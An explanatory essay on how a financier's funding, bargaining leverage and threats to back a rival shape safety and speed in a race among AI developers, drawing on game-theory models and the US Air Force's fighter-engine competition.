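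Using two definitions of "careful", Jensen and colleagues find little support for the intuitive idea that a safety-minded financier should back the more careful runner. Under the first, the careful runner knows how hard safety is to achieve and its rival thinks it is easier than it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the financier should back the careful runner when the rival is wildly overconfident, but subsidising the rival is often safer when it is only somewhat overconfident. If either runner can cause a disaster, even a very large difference between the runners doesn't guarantee that backing the careful one is better.

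Under the second definition, the careful runner is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find that for many combinations of values, subsidising the less careful runner is safer, because that runner reacts more strongly to competition. If the careful runner gets cheaper computing power, the less careful one moves spending from safety to performance, and the careful runner may not be able to make up for the added danger. If the less careful runner gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful runner gives up little safety.

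This conclusion comes from a model in which both runners want to win and value safety only because a disaster would ruin the prize and harm them. Jensen and colleagues say that the argument doesn't apply to a runner that cares about safety for its own sake. They also study only discounts that the runner can spend as it likes, and leave discounts given in return for a promised level of safety to future work.

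### Funding and mutual restraint

The runners in these models choose once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research raises a threshold at a steady rate g, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is past the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows by α with each unit of its own progress and shrinks by a smaller amount, β, with each unit of its rival's.

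Under restraint, a leader that is close enough to the threshold waits for its rival to catch up, and both then advance along the threshold together. Under racing, both always go at top speed. In the simplest version, the hazard is the same whenever the frontier is beyond the threshold. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium if this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only restraint is if it is above (1 − g)α. Both are equilibria if the hazard lies between these values.

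The limits come from two comparisons. Racing moves a firm ahead of the threshold by 1 − g in each unit of time. When both firms race, each gains α − β per unit of progress, because its rival's progress offsets part of the benefit. If the hazard is lower than this joint gain, both would rather race than hold back together. But a firm that slows down alone loses the full α, because its rival keeps going. Both firms may therefore keep racing at hazards where they would prefer to hold back together.

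Funding could change any of these quantities. The effects are inferred by putting different numbers into the two limits, and are not Fudenberg and Koh's own findings about financiers. The starting case has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| | Only racing if the hazard is below | Only restraint if the hazard is above | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
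| Own progress pays more (α = 3) | 1.0 | 1.5 | Racing |
| Top speed of both firms doubles | 1.5 | 3.0 | Racing |
| Safety advances faster (g = 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.5 | Restraint |

A financier that pays a bonus for each advance in capability raises α, and one that supplies more computing power may raise the top speed. Either could end an agreement that the firms could previously keep. Funding safety research that both firms can use has the opposite effect, since Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress favours restraint, though it may not be enough. When the hazard grows in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

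*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an outside body that would pay for safety research out of the surplus that the race produces. Developers would join voluntarily. In the paper's model, faster learning about safety shrinks the range of situations in which developers race at an expected loss. The proposal avoids giving either developer an advantage, but the developers still have to agree to pay.

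The form of a payment to the runners also affects the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk it adds. Suppose a firm earns 10 a month, and the next step would add 1 to that but carry an 8 percent chance of disaster. The firm continues, because the 10 percent gain exceeds the risk. If a financier pays it another 10 a month for as long as no disaster happens, the same step raises its income by only 5 percent, and the firm stops. This too is an inference, and acting on it would be expensive, because the payment in the example is as large as the firm's whole profit. But it suggests that a steady income that would end with a disaster gives a runner a reason for caution that a progress bonus does not.

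A financier could also use its money to obtain information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy can undermine restraint, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms. Armstrong and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that knowledge of rivals' skill usually adds to the danger. Teams in their model choose precautions once and can't reward a rival for holding back, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. Better monitoring may backfire even when firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, if the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

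### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies a runner's reasons for refusing to slow down. Each of N developers chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. More of this research brings an earlier finish and, over most of the range, a greater chance of catastrophe. Each developer must decide how much safer a month's delay would have to make the race to be worth accepting.

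In Gan's three-developer example, a developer that delays by a month loses 0.25 percent of the value at stake because its rewards arrive later and 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. Gan assumes that each developer produces a third of the danger, so a delay by one removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. A developer will therefore delay alone only if the safety benefit of a joint delay is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this figure the hurdle. It measures the reduction in total hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks, not the change in the final probability of disaster.

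The general formula is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. The monthly discount rate is r, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything at stake, which is half in the example. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much an early finish helps. At its value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle has three parts:

- 0.25 percent for the delay in rewards
- 0.50 percent because each developer counts only its own third of the danger
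- 7.5 percent for the contest over the prize

If a common rule slows everyone equally, nobody falls behind and only the first part remains. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 0.25 percent. Developers then cut research from 50 percent of their computing power to 0.06 percent, which lengthens the race from 18 to 69 months. If they keep 5 percent of their computing power on safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 5.8 percent.

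The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. Gan chose κ so that developers would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 percent is therefore what the contest would have to contribute for developers to race that fast, and nobody has measured it. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race to 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The gap between racing and a common rule is then smaller but still large.

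By the same formula, the risk also depends on how a financier pays. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100 and the developers' other stakes are worth 100 in total. A financier promises another 200, payable only if there is no catastrophe. If the winner gets all of it, the prize rises to 75 percent of everything at stake. If every developer that finishes gets an equal share, the prize falls to 25 percent. For those shares, Gan's results give an 81 percent chance of catastrophe in the first case and 49 percent in the second, compared with 75 percent without the promise. Applying these results to a financier is an inference, but it is a reason to be wary of purchase contracts that only the first developer to finish can win.

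A financier can also add a runner by funding a newcomer. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two developers to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier found the reverse. In that model, all players perish if activity exceeds an unknown threshold, and additional players make the others less reckless. Most of the danger comes from going from one competitor to two. Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because an unskilled team that took big risks is less likely to win in a larger field. The case against funding newcomers is therefore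 strong in most, but not all, of these models.

### When required safety leads to faster racing

A financier might require a minimum amount of safety work as a condition of funding. Gan's model gives an estimate of what would happen if every runner had to comply. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power makes development less dangerous at any given speed, so each developer has less to fear from going faster. The three developers then raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, which leaves none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

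Gan's formulas imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the developers had kept capability research at 50 percent. Faster racing therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the safety gain. Gan finds a similar loss, of 26 to 34 percent, when safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful. The model may overstate the effect of the spending requirement because it leaves customer income out of the developers' payoffs, whereas a real company would hesitate to turn all its customers away.

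The requirement still makes the race safer, but a speed limit reduces the risk far more. When the runners spend the same 25 percent on safety and also follow a common rule on research, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but no speed limit, so in the model it can reduce the danger without slowing the race.

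Gan shows that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. A financier could in principle make publication a condition of funding. Gan warns that private research and delays in publishing would partly restore the race, and that foreign rivals could use the findings.

Rewards for safety work can also fail because of how rivals respond. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models an outside subsidy for developers that report hazards. A report helps others protect themselves, but it can also lead a rival to pursue the technology harder. Depending on the size of these effects, either a moderate subsidy minimises the risk of an accident or any subsidy increases it. This conclusion about outside money comes from the paper itself. Better defences against the reported hazards make the subsidy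 more useful, so a financier might do well to pay for those defences first.

All of this assumes the terms reach every runner. If only one of Gan's three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction from a rule for all three. Near the racing equilibrium, rivals respond to a small slowdown by easing off if the prize is large compared with their other stakes, and by speeding up if the prize is small.

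Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A firm's own promise may not be enough to convince its rivals. A financier could make the promise more believable by paying in instalments and stopping if the firm speeds up. The financier's role is an inference, and the arrangement works only if the firm can't easily replace the money.

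## Outside options and the power to set terms

The terms of a deal between a runner and a financier depend partly on how easily each could find another partner. Each side's outside option is what it would get by dealing with someone else. Bargaining theory is fairly exact about when such an option changes a deal.

Suppose a deal would leave a financier and a runner 100 better off in total than no deal. This 100 is the surplus. Both sides gain from any division that gives each of them something, so the size of the surplus doesn't determine how they divide it.

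### Taking turns to make offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. The party that receives a proposal either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer. The bargaining has no fixed end, but each refusal makes the surplus worth less to both sides, say 10 percent less.

If the financier proposes first, the runner can refuse and become the proposer one round later, so it will accept only an offer worth at least as much to it as waiting to propose. If the proposer's share is P, the other side must get 0.9P. The two shares add up to 100, so P is 52.6 and the other side gets 47.4. The financier makes this offer immediately and the runner accepts it. The proposer has a small advantage because waiting a round makes a deal less valuable, and this advantage shrinks as the rounds get shorter.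 If waiting a round reduces a deal's value by only 1 percent, the split is 50.25 to 49.75. Equally patient parties therefore divide the surplus almost evenly.

A financier might try to do better by announcing that it will never accept less than 80. If the runner believed this, it would do best to concede. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, exclude such outcomes by requiring every threat to be credible. After a refusal, the financier would rather keep bargaining than lose the deal, so the runner can ignore the announcement.

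The more impatient side gets a smaller share. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share is proportional to the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to the other side. If a month's delay reduces that value by 1 percent for the financier and 3 percent for the runner, the financier gets 75 percent and the runner 25 percent. A race could easily make the runner more impatient, because a runner waiting for money may lose the prize to a rival that is already at work, while a lender with many other borrowers loses only some interest. A prospective shareholder has less of an advantage than a lender, since its shares will be worth less if the runner falls behind.

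The even split also depends on the form of the cost of delay. Rubinstein considers parties who each pay a fixed sum for every round instead of losing a percentage of the surplus. If the first proposer's sum is even slightly smaller than the other party's, the first proposer takes the entire surplus.

### Two rules for outside options

Now suppose the financier could put its money into something unrelated to the race and gain 30. The runner has no other source of money. Economists have two rules for how the financier and the runner then divide the gains, which Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015) call deal-me-out and split-the-difference in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*.

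Under deal-me-out, an outside option affects the deal only if it beats what its holder would get anyway. The financier can expect 50 by staying, so its threat to leave for 30 isn't credible and it still gets 50. If the option is worth 70, the financier would leave unless the runner matched it. The runner needn't offer more, because the financier has no better option. Avner Shaked and John Sutton introduced this reasoning in a 1984 paper on unemployment.

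Under split-the-difference, the financier first gets the value of its outside option, and the two sides then divide the rest equally. If the total is 100 and the option is worth 30, they divide the remaining 70, so the financier gets 30 plus 35, or 65.

| Financier's outside option | Financier's share, deal-me-out | Financier's share, split-the-difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 65 |
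| 70 | 70 | 85 |

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that how to treat a fallback depends on why the parties want to settle. If they only dislike delay, nobody leaves the talks except by choice, and deal-me-out applies. In their other model, the talks may collapse after any refusal, even if both parties want to continue. A financier with 30 to fall back on has less to fear from a collapse than a runner with nothing, so even a modest option raises its share, as in split-the-difference. Negotiations during a race probably involve both motives, because the runner is in a hurry and the rival could finish at any moment, leaving nothing to negotiate about.

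The bargaining rule affects how much a financier gains by paying to improve its alternatives. Raising the value of its outside option from 10 to 40 adds 15 to its share under split-the-difference and nothing under deal-me-out.

Deal-me-out also depends on when a party can leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain that it assumes a party can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to save the deal. They contrast this with bargaining by telephone, where a party can hang up as soon as the other side refuses its offer. Shaked found several equilibria in that case, in some of which the other side takes a threat to leave seriously.

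### What bargainers do in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton compared the two rules in a 1989 laboratory experiment. Pairs of players took turns proposing how to divide £7, and the sum shrank by 10 percent after each refusal. One player in each pair could instead leave and collect a fixed amount, which was nothing, £2 or £4 depending on the group. Under deal-me-out, a £2 option should leave the split roughly even, and a £4 option should give its holder about £4. Under split-the-difference, holders of the same options should get about £4.50 and £5.50. The results were closer to deal-me-out. The £2 option made little difference, and holders of the £4 option tended to get about £4.

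People who only want to be fair would also choose an even split, so the £2 group is weak evidence for the theory. The £4 group is stronger evidence, because an even split would have given the holder less than it could get by leaving.

A later study, Kahn and Murnighan's *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), varied the cost of delay, the outside option, the chance that the game would end and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted they could get, and players with one seemed to expect this. Even so, players' behaviour tended to differ more where the theory predicted a larger difference.

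In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had players earn the amount they would receive if they failed to agree. In about a quarter of cases, one player had earned more than half the sum under negotiation and so would have lost by splitting it evenly. Players still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested both rules on informal agreements that people were tempted to break and found that a modified form of deal-me-out predicted the results best.

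Deal-me-out has therefore been the more accurate rule, but a financier in a strong position will probably get less than either rule predicts. The shortfall may be smaller for companies with professional negotiators and billions at stake than for people in a laboratory.

### When the option is the other runner

The outside options considered so far had fixed values. In a race, a financier's best alternative to backing one runner may be backing the other, and the value of that alternative depends on what the other runner is willing to offer.

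Suppose backing the leader creates a surplus of 100, backing the laggard creates 80, and the financier has money for only one of them. If the leader offers the financier 60, the laggard can offer 61 and still keep 19. The bidding continues until it reaches 80, when the laggard has nothing left to offer. The financier then backs the leader and gets 80 under deal-me-out or 90 under split-the-difference. The laggard receives nothing, but its bids cost the leader at least 30, since the leader would have kept 50 if it had no rival. The leader might pay even more if it expected a funded rival to harm it.

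The financier has to keep both negotiations open to get this result. If it had to break off with the leader before talking to the laggard, it would then split 80 evenly with the laggard and get 40. That is less than the 50 it could get from the leader, so under deal-me-out the laggard's existence would make no difference.

The financier can take part of its 80 as safety instead of money. Suppose proper precautions would cost either runner 30, and the financier will back only a runner that takes them. The two surpluses fall to 70 and 50, so the financier gets the precautions and at least 50 in money.

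With two financiers and one runner, the advantage shifts to the runner. If each financier could create a surplus of 100 and one asks for 40, the other can ask for 39. They undercut each other until the runner keeps all 100 and its backer earns only a normal return. If one financier could create only 80, the runner is still sure of at least 80.

Suppose there are two runners and two equally useful financiers, each able to back one runner. Both financiers must get the same amount, because a runner that was paying more would switch to the cheaper financier. That amount could be anywhere from 0 to 80, since the laggard would refuse to pay more. Nobody is left over to bid the terms up or down, so the outcome depends on things like patience. If the laggard and its backer split their surplus evenly, both financiers get 40 and the leader keeps 60.

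Adding one party to either side changes this. If a third runner worth 60 joined, it would offer up to 60 to avoid being left out, so each financier would get at least 60. If a third financier joined instead, it would accept almost nothing to avoid being left out, so the other two could get no more than that.

| Financiers | Surplus from backing each runner | Gain to each financier that backs a runner |
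|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 80 | 80 to 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100, 80 | 0 to 80 |
| 2 | 100, 80, 60 | 60 to 80 |
| 3 | 100, 80 | 0 |

Leverage in these examples comes from scarcity, so a larger fund can have less of it. A lone financier with enough money for both runners loses by turning either away, so each runner can bargain as if the other didn't exist. With even splits, the financier gets 50 from the leader and 40 from the laggard. Its total of 90 is no worse than before, but the leader now gives up only 50 instead of at least 80.

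### The Great Engine War

In the late 1970s, the US Air Force paid to create an outside option for itself, and the resulting contest between two makers of fighter engines became known as the Great Engine War. The Air Force was a customer that also funded development, and the companies competed for its orders, so the case resembles a purchase contract more than an investment. The fullest accounts are *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (Drewes, 1987) and *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm, 1993). Drewes was an Air Force colonel, and Camm worked on an Air Force-sponsored study at RAND, a research institute. Both accounts are favourable to the Air Force.

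Pratt and Whitney's F100 engine powered the F-15 and F-16 fighters. As the Air Force had asked, it produced about twice as much thrust for its weight as earlier fighter engines. But after it entered service in 1974, it wore out quickly and was expensive to maintain. It was also prone to stall-stagnation, a disturbance of the airflow that forced the pilot to shut the engine down and restart it in flight. This was especially dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine.

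The Air Force had no other supplier for the F100 engine, so its outside option was worth very little. Pratt & Whitney pointed out that the engine met its specification and offered to fix the faults only if the Air Force paid the full cost. Some generals thought they had agreed to share the cost of a digital control system, with the Air Force paying about $40 million. After they got the money from Congress, Pratt told them the project would cost $100 million.

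General Electric (GE) had lost the competitions to power these aircraft. In 1975 it used its own money to build a demonstration engine, partly from components of the engine it had designed for the B-1 bomber. In early 1979, the Air Force gave GE a 30-month, $79.7 million contract to develop this engine for fighters. GE received about 90 percent of the initial funding for new engine work and Pratt about 10 percent. When members of Congress objected, an Air Force general replied that Pratt's engines had already received more than $2 billion in development funding, against $0.7 billion for GE's. The Air Force was deliberately funding the company that was behind. According to Drewes, it wanted a standby engine and hoped Pratt would become more cooperative, but nobody seriously planned a competition at that stage.

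Pratt lobbied Congress to cut GE's funding. Camm thinks this mostly united the Air Force behind GE. Strikes at Pratt's subcontractors in 1979 then showed how risky it was to depend on one supplier. In 1981, President Reagan revived the B-1, which President Carter's administration had cancelled. The B-1's engine shared parts with GE's fighter engine, which helped cut the fighter engine's expected production cost by about a quarter. By then the fighter engine had also flown successfully in an F-16.

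Pratt made its first large concession in December 1982, as the Air Force was preparing to invite bids. It offered almost 2,300 engines at fixed prices, with warranties and other guarantees. Drewes says Pratt had refused such terms in 1977 and 1978. The timing fits deal-me-out, in which a weak option has no effect until it becomes good enough to use. It fits equally well with Camm's simpler explanation that Pratt did not at first believe the threat. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected better terms from open bidding. Some of the promised warranties also depended on further development that the Air Force would have had to fund.

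The formal request, in May 1983, covered about 2,000 engines over six years. Both companies had to quote prices for the whole order and for a quarter, half and three quarters of it. They also had to guarantee the engines against defects for three years or 1,000 flight hours. The warranty on the turbine and combustor had to last eight years or 3,000 cycles (a cycle is roughly one movement of the throttle from low power to high and back). A separate guarantee limited how often mechanics would have to remove an engine.

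Pratt's bid was competitive only if Pratt won the whole order. For any smaller share, it priced its warranty at about three times what the Air Force expected the covered repairs to cost. Pratt was in effect charging the Air Force extra for buying anything from GE. GE's warranty became cheaper if the Air Force split the order.

In February 1984, the Air Force bought 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt for the 1985 fiscal year. This 75–25 split overstates GE's share, because the Air Force had already ordered another 120 engines from Pratt for the same year. Pratt therefore supplied 160 of the 280 engines, or 57 percent.

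GAO, the government's audit office, found the Air Force's decision to split the order proper in its *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984). The two companies' bids were comparable for the whole order, but GE's was better for a split, mainly because of its warranty. Splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force justified this by citing future savings from competition, more responsive contractors, greater production capacity and protection against disruptions such as strikes.

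Developing the second engine was also expensive. Camm puts the Air Force's spending at $330 million on GE's engine and $227 million on Pratt's improved one, but elsewhere gives a combined figure of about $610 million. An entirely new engine would have cost about $1.5 billion.

Both engines were much better than the old F100. Camm reproduces these estimates from 1986, when the engines were only beginning to reach squadrons, so they don't reflect long service:

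| | Old F100 | GE's F110 | Pratt's improved F100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall-stagnations per 1,000 flight hours | 0.2–1.0 | 0 | 0–0.05 |
| Life of the engine's hot section, in cycles | 1,800 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Maintenance hours per flight hour | 8.5 | 3.3–4.3 | 4.0–4.6 |
| Engine removals per 1,000 flight hours | 7.3 | 3.0–4.0 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Cost per flight hour | $585 | $215–315 | $285–345 |

The effect on purchase prices is less clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote around 1990 that the Air Force paid much less for engines once competition began. Camm found only small concessions on the price of each engine in the annual competitions that followed. Comparing prices before and after 1984 can't separate the effect of competition from the normal fall in costs as a manufacturer gains experience.

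### Competition or a more mature engine?

Much of the improvement in durability might have come without a rival. Engineers had been working on the F100's faults since it entered service. In May 1980, GAO reported that the Defense Department had spent $534 million correcting faults in the F100 and the Navy's TF30, another Pratt engine, and planned to spend $420 million more between 1979 and 1984. Officials fully expected to show by 1981 that they could fix both engines, and then to end GE's programme. According to Camm, work within the existing repair programme raised the interval between major overhauls of Pratt's engine from 1,250 cycles in 1979 to 4,000 in the improved version.

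GE's engine was durable partly because of the company's work on the B-1 bomber. The B-1's mission had changed to low-altitude flight, which strained its engines more, so GE had worked on making their core last longer. The Air Force had also developed better tests for wear. People involved in both projects told Camm that they would have designed the same engines without the warranties. Both manufacturers made money from spare parts, so they had reason to resist making engines too durable. Camm doubts that competition would have overcome this resistance if the Air Force had not itself understood the engineering.

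Competition explains the contract terms better than technical progress does. Technical progress may have made Pratt's 1982 warranty offer less risky, but it doesn't explain why Pratt made the offer just as the Air Force was about to invite rival bids. Officials told Camm that competition let them get many contract changes free or on better terms. They also found GE less responsive after its early victories, which is what one would expect if it had been helpful earlier because it feared losing. Most of this evidence comes from the recollections of people who were proud of the result, and Camm notes that nobody could offer detailed or quantitative evidence of what competition achieved.

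The Air Force's leverage also had a limit. In the example with surpluses of 100 and 80, the leader gives up at least 80 because it would otherwise get nothing. Pratt and GE, however, came to realise that the Air Force valued competition too much to drop either completely, so each could push for somewhat better terms without fear of losing all its orders. The Air Force had already shown in 1984 that it would pay Pratt's higher prices to keep two suppliers.

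## The threat to fund the rival

A runner that refuses a financier may end up worse off than before the offer, unlike a buyer who walks away from an ordinary purchase, because the financier can fund the other runner instead. The externality on the loser is how much worse off a runner is when the financier funds its rival than when the financier funds no one.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how much a seller can earn from this kind of harm. The seller has one object, which it can sell to one buyer or keep, with no effect on anyone. If it sells, the buyer gains what the object is worth to it, and every other potential buyer loses an amount that may depend on who bought it. The seller can't charge a buyer that refuses to deal, or force it to take the object. But a buyer that refuses still suffers if somebody else buys, so its payoff from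 refusing depends on what the seller does next.

### What the financier can collect

Suppose a financier's money is worth 10 to either runner and a funded rival would cost it 30. Everyone knows these figures. The financier announces its rules, and the runners then accept or refuse at the same moment:

- If both accept, the financier funds neither, and each pays it 29.
- If only one accepts, the financier funds that runner for a price of 9.
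- If both refuse, nothing happens.

| Payoffs (runner, rival) | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Runner accepts | −29, −29 | 1, −30 |
| Runner refuses | −30, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the rival accepts, the runner loses 29 by accepting and 30 by refusing. If the rival refuses, the runner gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Accepting is better either way, so both runners accept, and the financier collects 58 without funding anyone. The differences of 1 only break ties and can be arbitrarily small, so the financier can collect almost 30 from each runner.

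Now suppose the money is worth 40 to a runner and the harm is still 30. If both runners accept, the financier funds one of them, charging it 69, and pays the other 1. If only one accepts, that runner pays 39. The runners' payoffs again match those in the table. When both accept, the funded runner pays 69 for something worth 40, while its rival loses 30 and gets 1. Ignoring the tiebreakers, the financier collects 70 from the runner it funds and nothing from the other, which already suffers the worst harm the financier can do to it.

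Jehiel and colleagues prove that, apart from the tiebreakers, no other procedure earns the seller more. The maximum is the sum of the worst harm each buyer fears, plus the net gain from a sale if there is one. Those harms add up to 60 in both examples. In the first, funding a runner would create 10 of value and 30 of harm, so the financier does better to fund nobody. In the second, it creates 40 of value and 30 of harm, which raises the total to 70.

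An ordinary auction would also raise 70 in the second example, because each runner would bid up to the value of the money plus the harm of losing the auction. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows that two bidders would bid this way. In the first example, an auction would raise only 40, and one of the runners would get the money. The more elaborate rules raise 60 and leave the race unchanged, so a financier can have a lot of leverage without speeding anyone up.

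### Safety as the payment

The financier could ask for precautions instead of cash. In the first example, each runner would accept precautions costing it up to 30 to stop the financier from funding its rival, even if it received no money itself. If it also received the money, it would accept precautions costing up to 40 in the first example and 70 in the second. Those limits would be 10 and 40 if refusing only left it without funding and didn't send the money to its rival.

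Taking precautions hurts a runner's chance of winning more if its rival doesn't take them too. Suppose a runner loses 10 directly by doing a safety test, and another 25 in lost ground if its rival skips the test. A financier that threatened only one runner could not get it to do the test, because it would lose 35, and the most it fears losing if the financier funds its rival is 30. If the financier required the test of both runners, neither would lose ground, and each would lose only 10.

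Taking precautions also takes longer than handing over cash. A runner that agreed to them because of the threat has a reason to drop them once the financier has spent its money elsewhere or the rival no longer needs it. The financier would therefore have to keep the money available for as long as it wanted the runner to comply.

Jehiel and colleagues also study buyers who know privately how much the object is worth to them and how much harm they would do with it. In an example with two buyers, both figures are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, say from 0 to 100. The threat still works, even though neither buyer knows how much harm the other would do. Each buyer pays at least 37.5, even if it has no chance of getting the object, and the seller collects about 111 on average.

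In this version, a financier will struggle to avoid reckless runners by asking them how much harm they would cause. The harm a buyer causes falls on others, so the buyer will report whatever level suits it best. Jehiel and colleagues show that a buyer's chance of getting the object therefore can't depend on the harm it reports. A runner that would also suffer in a disaster has some reason to be honest, but a financier would still do better to inspect the runners than to rely on what they say.

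### Threats and promises the financier must keep

The financier in the first example must commit to funding the rival if a runner refuses, and to funding nobody once both have paid. In lecture slides on the model, *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, Kodritsch (2011) calls this ability to commit critical.

A financier that only wants a return can easily make a credible threat to fund a runner's rival, since the rival will pay up to 10 for the money. The promise to fund nobody is harder to keep. After collecting 30 from each runner, the financier still has its money and could offer it to one of them for 5. That runner and the financier would each gain 5, while the other runner would suffer the harm it had just paid to avoid. Runners who foresee this won't pay for the promise. The financier's best option is then to auction the money for about 40, which speeds up the race.

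A weapons seller can make a promise not to arm a buyer's rival believable by destroying the weapons. A financier could make its promise not to fund a rival believable by tying up its money in a long loan to someone outside the race. It could then no longer threaten to fund either competitor, so it would have to collect payment from both when it signed the loan.

McAfee and Schwartz study the same temptation in a supplier that sells to competing firms in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (1994). Each firm fears that the supplier will later change a competitor's contract to benefit itself and that competitor at the firm's expense. They show that a clause promising every firm equal treatment generally fails to solve this problem, even if the firms are identical. The runners illustrate one reason. If the financier had enough money for both, the second runner could use such a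 clause to also buy funding for 5. It would gain 5 on the purchase but still lose 30 because its rival had the money. McAfee and Schwartz suggest that suppliers adopt cruder commitments, such as exclusivity, to reassure the firms.

Secrecy makes the financier's threat harder to believe. Runners who can't see each other's contracts can't check that a refusal would send the money to the rival, or that a payment would keep it away. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) compares public and private offers. Its principal, who corresponds to the financier, gets the most from its threats when its deal with each party can depend on the others' replies, because it can then threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment.

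### A financier that fears the disaster

Jehiel and colleagues mention that a sale might harm the seller too, but they leave this case out of their analysis. It matters a great deal for a safety-minded financier, because its threat to fund a careless rival is hard to believe. Suppose the rival would pay 10 for the money and the financier values the added danger at −25. Carrying out the threat would leave the financier 15 worse off than doing nothing. The worst loss the runner has to fear therefore falls from 30 to zero, and the financier's only leverage is the value of its own money to that runner.

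If the rival is careful, the threat to fund it becomes believable again, but less frightening. Suppose the runner's fear of the threat is 30, with 20 coming from a lower chance of winning and 10 from the added danger. If the rival agreed to take full precautions, the fear would fall to 20, but the financier would gain leverage of 20 where it previously had none. The financier may therefore gain more by persuading the rival to accept its conditions than by making its threat sound worse.

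The financier could also bind itself in advance, for example by signing a contract that entitles the rival to the money as soon as the runner refuses. That would make the threat believable, but if the runner refused anyway, out of pride or because it misread the contract, the financier would have to fund the rival and create the danger it wanted to prevent.

### Splitting the money

The model has a single object that goes to one buyer, whereas a financier can divide its money between the runners. Dividing it need not reduce what the financier collects. In the second example, suppose half of the money is worth 20 to a runner and harms its rival by 15. If the financier gives half to each runner, each gains 20, loses 15 and will pay up to 35 to keep the rival from getting everything. The financier can still collect 70 in total, but both runners now have extra money to race with.

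If the harms simply add up, a financier with enough money to fund both runners fully can charge each of them 40, for a total of 80. That is more than it could get by funding only one. In the first example, funding both would bring in only 20, so the financier would still prefer to fund neither and collect 60. A financier that wants a return will therefore fund neither runner when its money would do them more harm than good, and speed up both when the money is valuable enough.

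### Why the runners don't refuse together

Each runner in the table loses 29 because both accept the financier's offer, and would lose nothing if both refused. The financier has created a Prisoners' Dilemma. Even if the runners promised each other to refuse, each would gain by accepting alone, because it would get the money for slightly less than it is worth.

Side payments might seem to solve this, since a runner that stands to lose 30 could pay its rival to refuse. In *Strategic Nonparticipation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu ask whether any agreement among the buyers and the seller would be safe from a group that could do better by leaving it. Most agreements fail this test:

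- If everyone agrees to leave the object unsold and nobody pays anything, the seller and one buyer can both gain from a cheap sale.
- If the buyers pay the seller to keep the object, they can all agree to pay less, because the seller can't force the object on anyone.
- If one buyer pays another to refuse, it can save money by paying the seller a smaller sum not to sell.

A sale can be stable only if the buyer values the object very highly. The price must be at least what the losers would pay the seller to stop the sale, and the buyer's gain after paying that price must be at least what the losers would pay it to decline. With two runners and a harm of 30 to the one that doesn't get the money, the money must be worth at least 60 to the one that does. It is worth less than that in both examples, so no agreement among the three parties is stable.

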